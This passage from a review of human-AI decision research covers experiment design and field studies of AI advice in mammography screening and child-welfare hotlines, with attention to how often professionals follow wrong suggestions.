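The meals were also very hard to judge. The 18 people who worked without the AI got 46% right on yes-or-no questions, no better than chance. People who saw explanations scored 74%, about what they would have got by copying every answer the AI gave. The reversal is good evidence that a proxy task can mislead, but dietitians, who can judge a meal for themselves, might respond to the explanations differently.

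### Enough information to choose well

Many studies go beyond measuring accuracy and conclude that people use advice badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* that an experiment can show that participants reasoned badly only if a perfectly rational person could have worked out the best answer from what the participants saw.

They define the best answer as the action a that gives the highest expected score:

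expected score of a = Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

- θ is one of the possible states of the world, such as "the flight is late".
- q(θ) is the probability of that state, given everything the person has seen.
- S(a, θ) is the score for taking action a when that state occurs.

One of their examples is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight after seeing an AI's prediction of delays. Suppose booking an on-time flight earns 1 point, booking a late one loses 4, and not booking scores 0. If q is the chance of a delay, booking has an expected score of (1 − q) − 4q, so it is worthwhile only when q is below 20%. A person who thinks the chance is 30% should not book, even though the flight will probably be on time.

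The refusal was still the best choice even if the flight then left on time. If nobody told participants about the 4-point penalty, those who booked may have been trying to do something else, such as guess the more likely outcome. Participants would also need a way to estimate q, for example by studying past flights alongside the AI's predictions.

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. The other 29 can't distinguish bad reasoning from a sensible guess about an unclear task, though their participants may well have reasoned badly.

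When people sensibly defer to a more accurate AI, the usual measure of overreliance still counts this as a mistake if the advice turns out to be wrong.

Easy tasks have an advantage because participants need to know less. Each tissue sample contained everything needed to classify it, so a perfectly rational observer could ignore the AI and make no mistakes. She would not need to know the AI's error rate or how the researchers scored misses and false alarms. A prediction about a defendant can't be certain, so participants in that task would need to know how accurate the tool is and how heavily each kind of mistake counts.

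Giving participants all the information they need to make the best decision can make an experiment less realistic. A doctor may not know how often her AI software errs on patients like hers. An experiment that withholds this information can be used to predict what such doctors will do, but it can't show that they are irrational. Giving some participants the information and withholding it from others would show how many mistakes come from not having it.

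### Learning who was right

Lin and colleagues treat immediate feedback as an unrealistic advantage, while Berger and colleagues treat the lack of it as an unrealistic handicap. Both can be right, because feedback differs between jobs. A weather forecaster can check tomorrow's forecast within a day, but a judge may never learn what happened to a defendant.

Berger and colleagues base their argument about feedback on a re-analysis in which 10 studies with feedback produced 98 of the 370 effect sizes. The estimated difference in synergy between conditions with and without feedback was 0.34 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.69. The data favoured models in which feedback affects synergy over models in which it doesn't by a little over two to one, which is weak evidence.

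When the AI explained its answers, the estimated difference was 0.60 (95% interval 0 to 0.94), perhaps because people need feedback to learn which explanations to believe. But only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both explanations and feedback.

Berger and colleagues also checked whether other known differences between the studies explained the pattern, and its direction stayed the same in all 12 models. The evidence is still correlational, so they call for experiments that vary feedback directly.

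Lin and colleagues varied feedback directly, but only for people working alone. Their results suggest that feedback could improve decisions with AI either by making people better at the task itself or by teaching them when to trust the AI. To separate these effects, an experiment needs four groups, one for each combination of feedback or no feedback and advice or no advice. If feedback helps people with advice no more than it helps people alone, they probably learned about the task rather than about the AI.

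A realistic study should also give feedback only on the kinds of cases where people get it in practice. A radiologist who orders a biopsy finds out whether her suspicion was right, but she may hear nothing about patients she sent home. She can learn that many of the software's alerts are false without learning how many cancers it misses. Experimenters could imitate this by revealing the answer only when a participant calls a case positive. Participants would learn more about the software's errors than a radiologist can if they saw every answer, and less if they saw none.

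### Pay and invented advice

People in online studies have no patients or defendants to worry about, so researchers often use money to make participants' answers matter. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers that appeared up to November 2023 and used online workers. In 47 of them, the researchers described both a basic payment and a bonus. Most didn't explain how they chose the basic pay.

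What a bonus rewards can matter as much as its size. Dressel and Farid paid $1, plus $5 to anyone who got more than 65% of the yes-or-no answers right. Under that rule, someone who is barely convinced that a defendant will reoffend gives the same answer as someone who is certain. Lin and colleagues asked for probabilities instead and based a bonus of up to $5 on the score

1 − (Y − p)²

where p is the probability the participant reports and Y is 1 if the arrest happened and 0 if it didn't. This rule rewards honesty. Someone who believes the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.84 for reporting 20%, but only 0.80 for reporting zero.

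Neither scheme treats one kind of mistake as worse than the other, though real decisions often do. An experimenter could deduct 10 cents for a missed disease and 1 cent for a false alarm. Participants would then lose less money on average by calling a case positive whenever the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, so someone who called many healthy cases positive might be making good decisions. Small payments can't reproduce the fear of harming a patient, but they can at least set a realistic ratio between the penalties for the two mistakes.

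Experimenters also commonly write the advice themselves. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven used simulated AI, and 20 recruited lay people or online workers. The reviewers worry that neither practice reproduces how people behave with a real system in their own work.

Whether a simulated AI can replace a real one depends on what the researchers want to learn. If they want to know whether a wrong label can mislead people, it hardly matters who wrote the label, as long as participants believe it came from an AI. The source matters more if they want to know whether people can recognise the AI's mistakes, because a real system's mistakes might be harder or easier to see than simulated ones. For example, Buçinca and colleagues' simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, an error people can spot by looking at the photograph.

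Experimenters can avoid inventing the AI's errors by running a real system on a random sample of cases and showing participants its recorded answers. They still control what everyone sees, and the errors occur on the cases the system actually gets wrong. Recorded answers don't work for a chatbot, because its replies depend on what each person asks.

### What a study can leave out

Dressel and Farid used real defendants, and Buçinca and colleagues used the same photographs in both of their experiments. Although the material was realistic, the results still changed when the question or what participants learned changed. Experimenters should therefore decide what to keep by starting from their claim and asking which features could change the answer.

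| Claim | What the study has to keep | What it can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice can cause errors | A group that judges the same cases alone | Real cases, professional participants and a real AI |
| People use advice irrationally | Enough information to work out the best answer, including how the researchers score it | The usual mix of cases and the look of the workplace |
| One kind of explanation helps people catch the AI's errors | People's freedom to make their own decision and ignore the explanation, and errors like the real system's | The usual share of wrong advice, if the study reports results for right and wrong advice separately |
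| Users will learn when to trust the AI | Feedback as slow and incomplete as at work, and the real pattern of errors | The exact appearance of the software |
| The software will make a court or hospital more accurate | Cases with known weights, the real system's advice, the people who will use it, and their usual information, feedback and consequences | Very little, unless other evidence shows that a feature doesn't matter |

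The third column assumes that leaving a feature out won't change how people behave, which researchers often can't know in advance. They can test several features in one experiment by combining them. Three features with two versions each make eight groups, and every participant helps estimate the effect of all three. Testing one feature at a time would be simpler, but it could miss interactions like the one in the violence question, where low prevalence was most harmful when people also had no feedback.

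## Do results from test tasks hold in real work?

Radiologists and child-welfare workers already use AI advice in their jobs, so researchers can compare laboratory results with results from real work. But the AI, the workflow, the people and the outcome measured usually differ too, and any of these, rather than realism, could explain a difference in results.

### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

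In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with a simulated AI. The AI suggested a BI-RADS category for each mammogram, using the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
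|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. They were professionals reading real mammograms, so the copying in the tissue-sample experiments probably wasn't just a result of using volunteers and coloured dots.

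The experiment can't show how many of the errors the AI caused, though, because no radiologists read the mammograms without it, as Diagnostic Imaging noted. The task was clearly not easy, since the radiologists got about a fifth of the answers wrong even when the AI's suggestion was right. If the mammograms with wrong suggestions were about as hard as the others, and right suggestions did no harm, radiologists working alone would have got at least a fifth of those mammograms wrong. The wrong suggestions would then have caused at most 75% of the inexperienced radiologists' errors on those mammograms and 68% of the very experienced radiologists' errors. If both groups would have been wrong 40% of the time alone, these shares fall to 50% and 27%.

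AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a second experiment, which used eye tracking. When the AI cleared mammograms that showed cancer, radiologists found far fewer of the cancers and gave those cases less visual attention. This fits Vicente and Matute's suggestion that people look less carefully once a label gives them an answer.

### Two studies of real screening

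*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the PRAIM study of 461,818 women screened at 12 sites in Germany. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms. If either radiologist found something suspicious, a conference decided whether to recall her for more tests.

For each examination, the radiologists could choose whether to use software from Vara, a company that employs some of the researchers. The software tagged 57% of the examinations as clearly normal. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they saw nothing suspicious in an examination that the AI rated as highly suspicious, so that they could reconsider.

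Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled about the same share of women in both groups. These figures are statistically adjusted because some radiologists used the AI software to read examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the rest. Before the adjustment, the detection rates were closer, at 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, and recalls were more common with the AI (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000). Eisemann and colleagues got similar results from several other methods of adjustment, but they couldn't rule out every difference between the groups as a randomised trial could.

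More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, which is confined to the milk ducts and may never spread, so some women will have treatment they didn't need. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, wasn't statistically significant.

MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned women to mammography screening with or without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results, which concern interval cancers. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screenings or within two years of the last one. They include cancers that the radiologists missed, so their number is a better measure of error than the number of cancers found at screening.

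The trial randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (HealthDay, 2026). That is roughly 82 cancers against 93. The difference could easily be chance, but the result was enough to show that screening with AI was not worse by more than the margin the researchers allowed. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear in both groups. Screening without AI found 73.8% of the cancers, and screening with AI found significantly more.

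These studies differ from the experiment in almost every respect.

| | Dratsch and colleagues | PRAIM | MASAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Simulated, with errors that the researchers chose | Commercial software | Working AI system |
| Advice | A category for each mammogram | A "normal" tag, or an alert after the radiologist has judged the case | A risk score and marks on suspicious areas |
| Readers | One radiologist | Two radiologists, then a conference if either is suspicious | One or two radiologists, depending on the AI's score |
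| Comparison | Right suggestions against wrong ones | Examinations that radiologists chose to read without AI | Women assigned at random to two readers without AI |
| Outcome | Correct category | Cancers found and women recalled | Interval cancers |

In MASAI, the AI also determined how many radiologists would read each mammogram, as Lund University explains. The trial therefore tested the marks on the images and the new workflow together, and its results can't show the separate effect of each.

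### Why better screening doesn't mean better judgment

People can improve just by copying a more accurate AI, so better average screening results don't show that radiologists resist wrong advice. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the examinations that the AI tagged as normal. Radiologists would have missed every cancer among them, yet the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, almost the same as the actual increase. The recall rate would have been 15% lower. So hardly any of the improvement depended on radiologists catching the AI's mistakes on those examinations.

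Radiologists in the AI group still found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations tagged as normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist submitted a report through the AI software, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. At that rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found about 36.

The tag may have made some radiologists less careful, which would fit the laboratory experiments. But with only 45 cancers, the difference is borderline statistically significant. Radiologists who noticed something suspicious may also have switched to their usual program to examine it, which would have moved the cancer into the comparison group. And radiologists in both groups sent about 5% of the normal-tagged examinations to a conference, which suggests that those using the AI hadn't stopped looking.

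Even if the tags caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the safety net more than made up for it, since radiologists diagnosed 204 cancers after its alerts made them reconsider. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software would care mostly about the balance between these two numbers, but a researcher studying whether people follow wrong advice needs the number of cancers missed because of the tags, which is much harder to measure.

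The software also recorded reading times. The median was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those with neither a tag nor an alert. Radiologists may have relied on the tag, but clearly normal mammograms are probably quicker to read anyway, and the researchers couldn't measure reading times without the AI.

### What the alerts can tell us

The safety net resembles an experiment in which people answer before they see the AI's advice. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their judgment after 1,077 of them (48%). Of the women in those 1,077 cases, 541 were recalled after a conference, and 204 of those recalled had cancer.

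The other 873 accepted alerts did not lead to a cancer diagnosis. If they were false alarms, accepting them counts as overreliance under the usual definition. But about one in five accepted alerts led to a diagnosis, so sending all of these cases to a conference was sensible.

Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts. Eisemann and colleagues didn't yet know how many of those women had cancer, and expected to find out after two or three years. Without that number, nobody can calculate how often radiologists accepted alerts that were right (r in the earlier formula). That rate would be about 94% if 1% of the rejected alerts were cancers, which would suggest excellent judgment, but only about 64% if 10% were, which would suggest serious underreliance.

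The baseline error rate is also hard to determine. Screening without AI missed about 26% of cancers in MASAI. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI at British screening services, the first radiologist to read each mammogram missed about 56%. But the British figure is for one reader instead of two, and the researchers followed the women for longer (39 months), so the figure may include cancers that weren't visible at the screening. Neither figure is comparable with an experimental baseline, because in experiments researchers decide in advance which answers are right.

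The British study also found that an AI's scores can shift when it moves from archived cases to live ones. The researchers first tested the AI on 115,973 archived mammograms, then ran it at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. Its scores on the live cases differed enough that the researchers needed to recalibrate the threshold for calling a mammogram suspicious. If this happened in a hospital, the staff might appear to use advice worse than people in the laboratory did, even though only the advice had changed.

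According to *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading*, older programs that marked suspicious areas on mammograms had benefits in experiments but not in clinics, where they led to more recalls, more biopsies and longer reading times without improving cancer detection. This is the clearest difference between experimental and clinical results in mammography, and it concerns the benefit of advice rather than the harm.

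### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Deliberately giving professionals wrong advice about real people is rarely ethical, but a software fault once did so at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the fault in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. When someone reports that a child may be at risk, a call worker decides whether to send an investigator. Since August 2016, a program has used county records to score most reports from 1 to 20, based on how likely the child is to go into care or be reported again. If the predicted risk of going into care is high enough, the program flags the case, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

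Some of the program's database queries wrongly returned zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared cases where workers had seen similar numbers. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, but about 30% of the others. Investigators offered services to more than half of the families they visited in the cases scored too low, compared with 15% in the others, which suggests that the workers were right to be concerned.

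Unlike many of the tissue-sample participants, the workers seem to have resisted wrong advice, but they may have ignored the score altogether. Someone who never looked at it would also have investigated more of the cases it underestimated, because the call and the county's records would have made those cases look worrying.

The workers did change their decisions after the program was introduced. They investigated 71% of flagged cases, up from 58% of the cases that would have been flagged before, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%. However, a later paper by the same researchers with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), suggests that the flag had more influence than the numerical score. It used a statistical model that accounted for the worker, the month and the type of allegation. Outside the highest-risk cases, decisions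 did not follow the score significantly more closely than before workers could see it, though a further check found some influence at the higher scores. If workers paid little attention to the score, a wrong score could not have misled them much.

Mistaken flags are a better test, because workers needed a supervisor's approval to override them. The two papers' findings seem to conflict. In 2020, the researchers reported that workers investigated 57% of cases with a mistaken flag, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, and concluded that workers were better at overriding mistaken flags. In 2022, they compared cases with mistaken flags to similar cases that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the mistaken flag, and these investigations seemed less likely to lead to services.

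Both results can be true, because a mistaken flag may have caused some unnecessary investigations even though workers followed it less often than a correct one. The second comparison is more useful for measuring harm, because it estimates what workers would have done without the flag. But it rests on only 41 mistaken flags, and the result (p = 0.02) did not meet the researchers' threshold of 0.01.

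The fault also didn't occur at random, so cases with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in ways the model didn't capture. The scores were wrong in the sense that the program miscalculated its own prediction. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a particular child, and we can't learn from the fault how workers handle that more ordinary kind of error.

The workers also had advantages over people in most experiments. They heard about the allegation, which the program didn't use, and could look up the records behind the score. They had also learned the job before the program existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether new workers, who had never made these decisions without a score, would notice the program's mistakes as well as the experienced workers did.

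Other research on the same program compares the workers' decisions with those it would have made alone. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, found that the program's decisions would have differed more by race than the workers' did. Fogliato and colleagues found that, with the program's help, workers investigated 62% of cases involving Black children and 53% of other cases. Investigating the highest-scoring cases instead would have changed these figures to 66% and 51%. The workers' overrides therefore narrowed the gap, but this doesn't show whether they were right about individual children.

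### A randomised trial of a similar score

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a randomised trial of a similar program in a Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each morning to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of the families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of going into foster care. The trial included 4,681 children, and the teams consulted the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

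Grimon and Mills measured whether the children later went to hospital, which is closer to what matters than agreement with the program. They combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. The index was 0.05 standard deviations lower when teams had access to the score (p = 0.046). Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, but that drop alone wasn't quite significant (p = 0.068). The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the way they combined them, so the index result, which is close to the significance threshold, needs confirmation. The improvement didn't appear when teams tried to see a score but the system was temporarily down, which is some evidence that the scores caused the improvement.

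Surprisingly, the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores, and the total number of investigations stayed about the same. They seem to have chosen different children for reasons other than a high score. Investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had access to the score, compared with 6% when it didn't. The teams' notes also mentioned family structure and changes over time slightly more often. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, so they could give more attention to the new allegation.

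The Colorado score could help even when a team went against it, because it prompted the team to think about information the program didn't have. An experiment that measured only how often people switched to the AI's answer would have missed this benefit. In the tissue-sample task, by contrast, a label could help people only if they adopted it.

The trial also supports the idea that difficulty matters, since nearly all of the benefit was in complex cases. Access to the score reduced the harm index by about 0.1 standard deviations when the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes, and made no difference otherwise. The pattern was similar for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes. But children in these cases were also more likely to come to harm, so the benefit may have been larger only because there was more harm to prevent.

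The researchers didn't introduce any wrong scores, so the trial can't show how often the teams would have followed them. The working conditions probably offered some protection against following wrong scores. Several people had to agree on each decision, and the researchers report that the teams had practised with examples where following the score would have been a mistake.

### Measuring resistance to wrong advice at work

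None of these field studies reports a figure comparable to the 31% of opportunities in which the tissue-sample AI misled people. The mistaken flags in Allegheny County and the "normal" tags in Germany are limited evidence that professionals sometimes follow wrong advice at work. The effect is in the same direction as in the laboratory, but 41 flags and 45 cancers are too few to show whether it is similar in size.

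A randomised trial could do better by hiding the "normal" tag from some radiologists, without denying any patient an alert. But by the earlier sample-size formula, it would need about 260,000 normal-tagged examinations in each group to detect a fall from 2.3 to 1.3 cancers found per 10,000 such examinations. PRAIM, which included nearly half a million women, had about 262,000 normal-tagged examinations in total.

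A cheaper method would be to adapt the study in which Evans and colleagues slipped old mammograms into radiologists' ordinary work. Researchers could insert confirmed cancers that the AI had actually missed, and show the AI's "normal" tag on half of them. Radiologists would read these with their own software, among their usual cases. No current patient's diagnosis would depend on the inserted cases, although reading them would take time away from patients. Comparing how many cancers the radiologists missed with and without the tag would show how many errors the tag caused.
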